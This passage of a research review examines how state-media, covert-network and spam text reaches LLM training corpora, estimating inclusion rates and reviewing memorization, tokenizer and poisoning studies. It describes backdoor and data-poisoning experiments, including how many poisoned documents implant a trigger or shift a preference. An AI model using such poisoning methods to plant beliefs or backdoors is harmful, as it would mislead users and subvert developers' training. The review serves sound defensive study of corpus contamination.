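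### How much comment text gets through

Coordinated accounts do not need websites of their own, because they can write in the comment sections of other people's. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text could reach a corpus this way. They took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. Then, working only on stored copies, they replaced the existing comments with short texts of their own and put the pages through the same extraction program and filters that Olmo 3's developers had used. The inclusion probability, meaning the chance that such text ends up in the final corpus, is a product of three terms:

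$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

$$= 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

The first term is the share of pages with comments, the second is the chance that the inserted text survives extraction, and the third is the chance that the page then passes every filter. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% passed the language filter and 47.1% passed the quality filter, so the third term is $0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055$. If every page with comments had received an inserted comment, 0.13% of crawled pages would enter the corpus with one.

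For text that wasn't aimed at a model, the original comments give a better estimate. Pages that still had them passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which raises the product to $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.072$, or 0.18%. The two results are close because the filters evaluate each page as a whole and keep or remove a comment along with the article above it. A few dozen words seldom change whether a long page passes.

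Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach a corpus, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after the rules and deduplication. A fairer comparison stops before the quality filter. About 15% of all crawled pages get that far, and $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.288 \times 0.404$, or 0.28%, of all crawled pages would get that far and still contain an inserted comment. If deduplication affects pages with and without inserted comments equally, those with them would make up nearly 2% of the documents, almost thirty times Wikipedia's share.

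Counting documents exaggerates the importance of comments, though, because an inserted comment is only a small part of its page. The inserted comments in this experiment averaged about 50 tokens, while the average web document in Dolma 3 at that stage has about 840. At those lengths, inserted comments would supply roughly 0.1% of all tokens, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia. By this estimate, comment sections are still a larger route into the corpus than Wikipedia, but only by a factor of two or three.

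These percentages help show how the filters behave, but they provide almost no information about how much propaganda enters a corpus. Most comments are honest, and Graf and colleagues did not measure what share comes from coordinated accounts. In a Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages, a rate of 0.18% means that about 3.5 million pages reach the corpus with comments. If one in a hundred of those pages had a comment from a campaign, the total would be 35,000 pages. If one in ten thousand did, it would be 350.

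The simulation's figure of 3.4% may also overstate how many pages accept automated comments, because many comment sections have spam protection that a saved page does not reveal. The survival rates come from a single pipeline. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA report that the filtering behind two other corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, discards 90% of the data. To keep more, they built a pipeline that depends less on hand-written rules. An inclusion probability calculated for any of these three pipelines could differ severalfold from the one for Olmo 3.

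### Posts from social platforms

Reddit is the best-documented source of social media text. Soldaini and colleagues built the Dolma corpus from sources that included 378 million Reddit posts, written between December 2005 and March 2023 and obtained from the Pushshift archive. After filtering, Reddit supplied 89 billion of Dolma's 3.06 trillion tokens, or about 3%. The researchers stored each comment as a separate document because small test models performed better when trained on separate comments than on whole threads. As a result, a reply is not in the same document as the post it answers.

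Soldaini and colleagues removed comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. This would exclude the typical output of a social media bot, since a standard post on X is limited to 280 characters. They also required comments to have at least three more upvotes than downvotes, and dropped posts that moderators had removed or that came from any of 26,123 banned or pornographic communities. The vote threshold removes spam that everyone ignored. They chose it to avoid remarks buried deep in a thread and emotionally charged arguments, not to stop networks of accounts that vote for one another, and it is weaker against those. The list of communities works only where a whole community was bad enough to ban, but a covert account would normally post in popular, legitimate ones.

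Reddit votes have also shaped corpora that contain no Reddit posts. OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. According to DFRLab, a successor called WebText2 made up 22% of the training mix for GPT-3, compared with 3% for Wikipedia. Accounts that promote a link on Reddit can therefore bring the linked page into a corpus built this way.

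Olmo 3's main pretraining mix has no separate Reddit source, but Reddit content is used in midtraining, a second stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills. The developers picked communities on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the stage. The choice of communities makes political campaigns less of a concern, but the rewriting removes users' wording and any link to an account. A researcher who suspected that bots had written some of the replies could not test for this using the corpus alone.

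Neither Dolma nor Dolma 3 lists X or Facebook as a source, but some forum text arrives through Common Crawl. Among the pages on which Graf and colleagues detected comments, 0.4% used the forum software phpBB and 0.3% used vBulletin. Facebook's comment plug-in appeared on 19% of these pages, but it normally loads comments in a separate frame, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts would save few of them.

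Companies that want more social media text now mostly get it from the platforms. Google and OpenAI each signed an agreement with Reddit in 2024 for access to its posts, and Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped the site without permission. X changed its terms in November 2024 to let it train AI on users' posts, and in 2025 it barred outside developers from using them to train foundation models. Meta began training on public posts by adult users in the European Union in May 2025, after already doing so elsewhere. Models from different companies have therefore probably been trained on text from quite different fake accounts, such as those on X for Grok and those on Facebook and Instagram for Meta's models.

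Unlike a crawler, a platform that trains on its own posts has login records and a list of the accounts it has removed for deception, so it could exclude those accounts' posts before training. It is unclear whether X or Meta does this, or whether Reddit passes such information to its customers.

Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had published next to nothing about their training data, not even its size or sources. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an inclusion probability for those models, because every term in the formula depends on the developer's crawler and filters. The figures for Olmo 3 show what is possible with published methods, but they are only a rough guide to what a company with its own crawler and licensed data would keep.

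### Links on Wikipedia and X

Campaign material can also enter a corpus when somebody cites it. DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 133 in the English edition. Many of the articles containing these links are biographies or chronologies of the war. A link is poor evidence that the sentence it supports is propaganda, because an editor may have used a Pravda page only for the date of an appointment. The Ukrainian articles also include detailed accounts of Russian losses, which the network's operators would be unlikely to want.

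When a Wikipedia editor repeats a false claim in an article, processing the article for a corpus makes the claim look more trustworthy. Olmo 3's developers reused the English and Simple English Wikipedia text from the first Dolma, which Soldaini and colleagues had prepared with a program that strips out markup, including footnotes. A person reading the article can see that the source is news-pravda.com, but a model trained on the stripped text gets the same sentence, in Wikipedia's neutral style, without the source.

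Little Pravda content could reach this model through Wikipedia, because its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, before most of the newer Pravda portals existed. The route may matter more for other models, since developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. Even Olmo 3's developers, who drew only 0.04% of their pretraining tokens directly from Wikipedia, devoted 3% of midtraining to reading-comprehension questions that a model had generated from Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia's links probably do little to help Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, find the Pravda sites, because Wikipedia marks external links "nofollow", which asks crawlers to disregard them, and CCBot honours the request.

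On X, many of the users who link to the Pravda network are trying to discredit it. Users can attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. DFRLab and CheckFirst analysed 153 notes that referred to Pravda sites. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated. But in just over two months of early 2025, CheckFirst also captured a sample of 2,018 ordinary posts that promoted news-pravda.com. X publishes the notes for anyone to download, so developers can get the rebuttals more easily than the posts they rebut. A developer who deleted every text containing a Pravda address would also delete the rebuttals.

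## How much has been found in corpora and in models' memory

Anyone can search a public corpus for known texts or web addresses. When a developer keeps its corpus secret, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as passages the model can reproduce or odd phrases in its vocabulary. Researchers have found plenty of state media text and commercial spam with these methods, but much less text from covert networks, partly because nobody has a full list of what those networks published.

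### Matching the wording of state media

Waight and colleagues' search of the Chinese part of CulturaX is the most thorough study of wording. Waight and colleagues compared its 189 million documents with about 423,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app. They split each document into all its sequences of five consecutive words. If the vectors $a$ and $b$ record how often each sequence occurs in two documents, their cosine similarity is

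$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

The score is 0 if the documents share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Waight and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match.

They set the threshold low because a web page often holds more than one article. Suppose an article has 400 sequences and a page has 1,600, with no repeats within either. If they share 160, the score is $160/\sqrt{400 \times 1600} = 0.2$, so a page can match by copying 40% of the article. But a page more than 25 times as long as the article would fall below the threshold even if it reprinted the whole article.

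Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by hand. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, they saw signs that the texts were copied from each other or from a shared source in 86% and 95% of cases, respectively. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably coincidences, but most are not.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Most of the matched documents share only some passages with state media, so a rate of 24% does not mean that the state wrote 24% of the text on a subject.

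Waight and colleagues say on their website that the overall rate is roughly 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference because it counts state media text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site, leaving out copies elsewhere. When the researchers searched for the text of 746,000 Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same way as for state media, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

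Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches supplied about 21,000 of the 3.1 million, and they include the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues suggest two explanations. Common Crawl collects newspapers that have to print government scripts, and, probably more often, official phrasing spreads across the Chinese internet without anyone coordinating it.

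The study therefore measures how far the state's wording has spread, not how much text comes from covert networks. A company that pastes a party slogan on its website is not hiding who runs it. Some of the commercial sites might be spam sites that copy news to fill their pages, but matching wording cannot show this. If a covert network wrote its own articles, they would hardly match the state's wording at all.

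The 1.64% figure probably understates state influence on Chinese text, because the two collections cover only some of the ways the government shapes the news. Match rates were higher when the researchers used 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news. This kind of search also cannot detect criticism that censors removed before the crawl.

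### Searching by web address

Searching for the addresses of known outlets is easier. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted every page from 1,183 addresses of state media outlets in FineWeb, an English corpus built from Common Crawl, and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They found 118 million pages, or 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls. They define state media broadly, including editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

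State media made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives the shares of all English pages:

$$\text{controlled: } 0.36\% \times 0.39 = 0.14\% \;\rightarrow\; 0.19\% \times 0.93 = 0.18\%$$

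$$\text{independent: } 0.36\% \times 0.61 = 0.22\% \;\rightarrow\; 0.19\% \times 0.07 = 0.01\%$$

Controlled outlets gained only a little, while independent ones almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking crawlers. This fits the evidence that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

The 93% figure also depends on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and the database they used had just reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

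State media's share is much larger in some languages with little text online. In FineWeb-2, it supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. State-controlled outlets account for about three-fifths of the state media pages in both Uyghur and Belarusian. A high share is not always a sign of propaganda, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent broadcasters.

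The Chinese figure is an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. Much of the difference is probably due to other sites republishing the text. If only 12% of the matched documents come from known government and news sites, a search by address would find about $1.64\% \times 0.12 = 0.2\%$. This result is close to the Chinese figure partly by luck, because the two studies used different corpora and lists of sites, but it suggests that a search by address can miss most copies of a state's text.

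Such a search also reveals little if it records only whether a site is present, because a domain with one archived page counts as much as a domain with a million. For example, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found content from 325 of 326 Chinese government and state media domains in Common Crawl, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting around internet censorship.

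A search by address can find a covert network's pages only if investigators have already exposed its sites. The clearest count is DFRLab's figure of roughly 40,000 archived pages from the English-language Pravda site. Even if all of them were in a single Common Crawl release of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it. The count covers just one of the network's more than 150 sites, so the total could be many times higher.

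A much larger figure for the network is unreliable. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains linked to the network and found almost 2 million documents from 2024 alone. But the hits go back to 2013, a decade before most of the portals existed, and two-thirds are in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and Ukraine's *Ukrainska Pravda* and Slovakia's *Pravda* are ordinary newspapers. The 306 domains probably included these or similar newspapers. Brandizzi compared the documents with typical propaganda phrases and classed only 2.68% as hardcore propaganda.

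The same doubt applies to Brandizzi's search of Nemotron, a filtered corpus from NVIDIA. The listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that the filters are poor at detecting subtle propaganda. However, if many of the matches are real newspapers, their high ratings were correct.

*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, by Hagar and Bandy, provides domain-level statistics for 96 Common Crawl releases and the URLs of the pages in three filtered corpora. A researcher with a carefully checked list of covert sites could use this data to count how many of those sites' pages remained after each corpus was filtered.

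### What models can recite

A model's memory is evidence about corpora that outsiders cannot search, but models can recite only a small part of their training text. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and note that the share rises with the size of the model and with how often a text appears in the training data.

They therefore began with phrases that a model was especially likely to have memorized. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most characteristic of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the original by edit distance. This is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A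 phrase counted as memorized if the distance was below 0.4, so a twenty-character ending could contain up to seven errors.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases and did at least as well on these as on the ordinary phrases. Messing, a co-author of the study, reports higher rates for newer models. The researchers chose the phrases for being common and distinctive, so the percentages are not estimates of how much state media the models trained on.

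Many of the phrases are also slogans. One that a model completed perfectly is an instruction to follow Xi Jinping Thought, strengthen the "four consciousnesses" and achieve the "two upholds". The model could have learned it from any of thousands of web pages. Waight and colleagues show that the state phrases are, if anything, less predictable than the ordinary ones. This makes it unlikely that the models were guessing, but it doesn't show that they learned the phrases from newspapers.

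A second test gives better evidence that the models trained on whole articles. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose a passage of three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of the passage. At least one model reproduced the rest for 37 passages, about 0.6% of the total. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26, and the older GPT-3.5 reproduced 10.

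Some of the passages are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Claude 3 Opus made no character errors when it continued a passage about building a loyal legal workforce. Three models correctly continued a report from May 2015 that China's central bank had cut its one-year lending rate to 5.1%, although they could have learned the figures from other coverage. Xi's message of condolence after the 2020 explosion in Beirut is weaker evidence, because such messages follow a formula that a model could use to come close to the original wording.

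Together, the passages make it very likely that these American models trained on Chinese state-scripted news, but they do not show which sites the text came from. An article that ran in thirty newspapers was probably also on Xinhua's own site, so the tests provide no evidence about covert networks.

DFRLab's tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base cover fewer texts but include a covert campaign. The model's two clearest successes were the RT article about biological laboratories and the CGTN press release. When DFRLab varied the model's settings for the press release, the model still gave the documentary's correct title, *The Legacy of War*, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

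Llama failed, however, to reproduce any articles from RRN, a news site run by the Doppelgänger campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. DFRLab concludes that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising language models. The test is too weak to support this. Suppose that every RRN page was in Llama's corpus and that the model could recite 1% of them. Twenty attempts would then all fail with probability

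$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

and it would take about 300 attempts to reduce that to 5%. DFRLab does not give the number of articles it tried. The true rate could be higher than 1%, because Llama is far larger than GPT-J, or lower, if most of the pages appeared only once.

The failure is therefore consistent both with Meta having filtered out the site and with the model having trained on thousands of its articles. It is even weaker evidence about the site's influence on the model, because a model can learn to repeat a claim from seeing it in many different wordings without being able to recite any one article.

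DFRLab could not run a meaningful test for the Pravda network. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and eleven months later Common Crawl still held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site. If the model failed to continue a Pravda article, the most likely reason would be that the article was published after Meta collected the data. DFRLab used this old model because few large base models are public.

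A proper test would need a large base model trained on crawls from 2025 or later, and text that is unique to the Pravda network. The network's sites mostly copy other outlets, so a model that reproduced one of their articles might have learned it from RT or TASS. Mistakes in the network's machine translations would be more useful, since a model that reproduced them would probably have seen the Pravda version.

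### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Commercial spam has left traces in the vocabularies of some models. A vocabulary is the list of tokens into which a model splits text, and developers usually build it by byte-pair encoding before training. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. A long phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the sample. Outsiders can read GPT-4o's vocabulary, although OpenAI keeps the model's training corpus secret.

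In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a panel of experts label the roughly 1,660 tokens in that vocabulary that contain more than two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted. Of these, 459 concern online gambling and 219 are sexual. The rest include phrases such as "watch online" and "free video", which legitimate sites also use. A detector the researchers trained flagged 1.0% of Chinese tokens of this length in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.2% in DeepSeek's.

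This does not mean that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese training text is spam. Each token counts once in the vocabulary, however often it occurs. Spam also produces long tokens easily, because it repeats the same names and slogans word for word, while ordinary writing combines shorter words in many different ways.

To estimate how common the spam is, Zhang and colleagues used the token numbers. The algorithm merges frequent pairs first, so a lower number usually means a more frequent token. They trained tokenizers on open corpora, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve of the form

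$$F(t_i) = e^{\beta_1} \, i^{\beta_2},$$

where $F(t_i)$ is the frequency of the token numbered $i$ and $\beta_2$ is negative. If $\beta_2$ were −1, token 100,000 would be twice as frequent as token 200,000. Real tokens scatter widely around the curve, so the researchers also fitted an upper and a lower curve to give a range.

They tested the method on mC4, a multilingual corpus that is one of the sources of CulturaX. From the curve, they estimated that polluted tokens make up 3.13% of its Chinese text. A direct count gave 2.14%, so the estimate was almost half too high but of the right order of magnitude. The ranges were less reliable. For three of four open corpora, at least 96% of the polluted tokens fell within a range fitted on another corpus, but for Dolma, the fourth, only 60–69% did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o's training data is more like Dolma or the other three in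 this respect.

The estimate for GPT-4o itself is based on a single token, number 185,946, which is the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. The curve puts this token at 0.000085% of the Chinese text. To estimate how much of the Chinese text came from pages that mention the actress, the researchers divided this figure by the name's share of the text on such pages in Common Crawl and got about 0.5%.

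That division multiplies the first figure by almost 6,000, and any error in the divisor carries over in full to the estimate. If the pages in OpenAI's data repeated the name ten times as densely as those in Common Crawl, the estimate would be 0.05% rather than 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues checked their result by mixing pages that mention the actress into the Pile, a mostly English corpus, at a rate of 0.5%. A tokenizer trained on the mixture gave the name the number 181,497, close to the original. This supports the curve but cannot confirm the divisor, because the pages again came from Common Crawl. The check also treats the 0.5% as a share of the whole mixture, although the estimate was for Chinese text alone.

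Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Their method does not support this ratio, because the two tokens' numbers differ by only 1.4% and the curve gives them nearly the same frequency. The ratio seems to come from a formula that weights tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-4o trained on much of this spam. The model correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones, and often could not even repeat the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam was present in pretraining but absent from later training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built the vocabulary from rougher text than it used for training, in which case these phrases were rare in the training data. The 0.5% figure is best treated as a rough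 estimate for the text used to build the vocabulary.

Spam can appear on otherwise ordinary pages. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in mC4 with mostly normal text but gambling spam at the top and bottom. The name of one betting game appears 67 times. Counting documents requires classing the whole page as either spam or news, while counting tokens makes it possible to separate the two. Neither method shows who inserted the spam or whether a network was responsible.

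### The figures and their units

Because these figures have different units and denominators, nobody can add them together or use them to rank state media against spam.

| Source | Where the text was | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | Chinese part of CulturaX | 1.64% | Documents that share wording with state-coordinated media |
| Li and colleagues | English FineWeb | 0.2–0.6% | Pages per crawl from state media sites, including independent broadcasters |
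| Li and colleagues | Chinese part of FineWeb-2 | 0.2% | Pages from state media sites |
| DFRLab | Common Crawl, before filtering | About 40,000 | Archived pages from one Pravda site |
| Brandizzi | Nemotron | 2 and 30 per million | Documents from a list of domains that probably includes ordinary newspapers |
| Waight and colleagues | Memory of five commercial models | 3–10% | Completed phrases, out of 1,000 chosen for being common and distinctive |
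| Waight and colleagues | Memory of the same models | 37 of 6,499 | Three-sentence passages that at least one model recited |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o's vocabulary | 46.6% | Chinese tokens of more than two characters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese part of mC4 | 2.14% | Text made up of polluted tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o's Chinese data (inferred) | About 0.5% | All text on pages that contain one name |

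## How such text changes what a model says in training experiments

A model can be trained on a text, and even memorize it, without the text affecting its answers to users. To test for an effect, researchers compare a model trained on the text with one trained without it. In these experiments, a few hundred documents produced one behaviour, while tens of thousands barely produced another. The effect depends heavily on what other text about the same subject is in the training data.

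### How a false claim competes with a true one

Each time a training text continues in a certain way, the training step raises the score the model gives to that continuation. If $z_y$ is the score of the token that came next and $p_y$ is its probability, the loss changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y).$$

Training pushes a model toward each token in the text, and the push is stronger when the model gave that token a lower probability. A false name with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, but only 0.10 once its probability reaches 0.90. Later copies of a claim therefore tend to change a model less than early ones.

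Text that contradicts the claim pushes the other way. Suppose that a corpus completes the same sentence falsely $n_F$ times and truthfully $n_T$ times, and that the model gives all its probability to these two completions. If $p$ is the probability of the false one, the loss on these sentences is

$$L(p) = -n_F \log p - n_T \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{n_F}{n_F + n_T}.$$

Ten false copies against 90 true ones give the false claim a probability of 0.10, and 100 false copies would raise it to 0.53. The formula does not include the size of the rest of the corpus, so a claim that makes up a tiny part of the corpus can still come out as more probable if hardly anyone has written the opposite.

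Real models only approximate this. Training usually stops before they have fully learned rare sentences, and they apply what they learn from one wording to others, so no exact boundary separates text that competes with a claim from text that doesn't. Still, the formula roughly predicts what happens when researchers train models on contradictory text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (January 2026) tested models on 1,000 items for which their training text gave two conflicting answers. GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Three newer models split even more evenly. When the researchers reworded the questions, GPT-2 XL produced both answers in 48% of cases and the other models did so in over 65%, so the wording of a question could determine which answer a user got.

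Churina and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on text about 52 well-known facts, and varied how much of that text was false. When 10% was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when 50% was false, and to between 55% and about 64% when 90% or more was false. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, but their results show this only for the top of that range.

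Typically 25–35% of the models' answers matched neither option. If this share was 30% throughout, false answers made up about 7–13% of the remaining answers at the lowest ratio, 39–47% at the middle one and 79–91% at the highest two. These percentages are close to the proportions of false claims in the training text about a particular fact. A false claim could reach 50% of the text about an obscure event while making up less than a millionth of a corpus.

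A model's preference often stayed stable for many training steps and then moved quickly to the false answer. When the training text was entirely false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens. A small effect at one dose is therefore weak evidence that a slightly larger dose would also have a small effect. Preferences shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones, which is surprising because the pretraining data must have included more accurate text about the widely known facts. That earlier text evidently did little to prevent the shift once the further training began.

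Later training on truthful text can restore a model's correct answer without undoing all of the damage. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) includes a task, Guess the Capital, in which a model has to use a fact to make a decision under a fixed rule. After training on corrections, some models gave the right fact again but had not recovered their ability to make the decision, a problem that testing only the fact would not reveal. Models trained on truthful text from the start, and then on the same corrections, could still make the decision.

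These experiments leave open whether models favour the truth when both sides are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability,

$$s = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + \dots + p_k},$$

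where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the problems could have made. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59% of the time, and smaller models showed no preference. When all the errors on a type of problem followed from a single false rule, models of every size preferred the correct solution only 43% to 49% of the time. These figures were slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter. A further test on models with up to 3 billion parameters kept the same random errors but used a learnable pattern to determine which error each problem got. This reduced the preference for correct solutions from 55% to 43%.

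When people independently misremember a date, their errors vary, but newspapers that reprint one government script all make the same claim. If Krestnikov's result extends from arithmetic to news, this coordination removes a modest advantage that the truth would otherwise have. The result may not extend that far, because the models were tiny by current standards and one of the false rules still lost to the truth, for reasons Krestnikov cannot explain.

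### What 250 documents can and cannot do

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining up to that time. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

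The measure of gibberish was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing among at each step. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference in share that made almost no difference to the result.

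The formula above shows that 250 propaganda articles would not necessarily change a model's belief. The trigger appeared nowhere in the clean text, so $n_T$ was zero, and the best prediction after the trigger was gibberish however much other text the model read. But other documents usually dispute a political claim. If 5,000 honest documents address the same question, 250 false articles make up less than 5% of the text about it, and the formula gives the false answer a probability of about 0.05. If only ten honest documents exist, the false articles make up 96%.

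So 250 articles could be more than enough to spread a rumour like the phone call between the Ukrainian president and the Belgian prime minister, which hardly anyone but the Pravda network and its source reported, but far too few to change what a model says about who invaded Ukraine. Even for the rumour, the backdoor result probably understates the number of articles needed, because every poisoned document demonstrated the same behaviour for hundreds of tokens, while a news article may state a claim only once or twice.

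250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that models barely learned a more complex behaviour even with 50,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues provide good evidence against the common belief that larger corpora automatically dilute harmful text. At each of two model sizes, 600 million and 2 billion parameters, they halved or doubled the usual amount of clean text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined the outcome. But dilution was unlikely to help much in this case, because the additional clean text had nothing to do with the trigger. Additional clean text about the war in Ukraine, by contrast, would compete with false claims about it.

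### Planted preferences and medical misinformation

Graf and colleagues planted text closer to ordinary opinion. For each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers, all favouring the same company for different reasons, such as cost or safety. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining text and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A score near 50% means no overall preference.

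The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the inserted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of their training tokens. The largest base model scored 52.5% without any inserted text, and the three rates raised its score by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points, respectively. After post-training on chat and safety examples, which contained none of the inserted text, the scores were only 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points higher than those of a clean model. Each score is an average over 60 test items, so the differences between these last three numbers are probably noise.

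The table orders its rows by number of tokens rather than by share of the corpus, which may not be what matters. Each percentage can be converted to a number of tokens because the models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The shifts are in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Rate | Inserted tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
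|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150M | 0.001% | 60,000 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260M | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 260M | 0.01% | 1.0 million | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
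| 1.3B | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 150M | 0.1% | 6.0 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 0.1% | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The shift in the base model closely follows the number of inserted tokens, whatever the model's size. About 260,000 tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 tokens produced an 11.1-point shift in a model eleven times as large, trained on eleven times as much text. Beyond a few million inserted tokens, adding more made hardly any difference. For base models, Souly's finding about absolute numbers seems to apply to a preference as well as a backdoor.

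This doesn't fit well with the idea that competing text protects a model, since a larger corpus should contain more text about Boeing and Airbus. One possible explanation is that ordinary web pages mention both companies often but seldom say which is better, so little text competed with the planted answers. Another is that larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution. The experiment also tested preferences between brands, on which the web has no settled answer, so the result might be different for a false claim about a well-documented event.

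A set of 250 articles that each state a claim once would contain about half as many statements as the smallest dose in the table, which was about 500 insertions and moved a base model by 3 points. The largest model's lowest dose was 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens per insertion, that is roughly 10,000 insertions, with each of the 40 texts repeated about 260 times.

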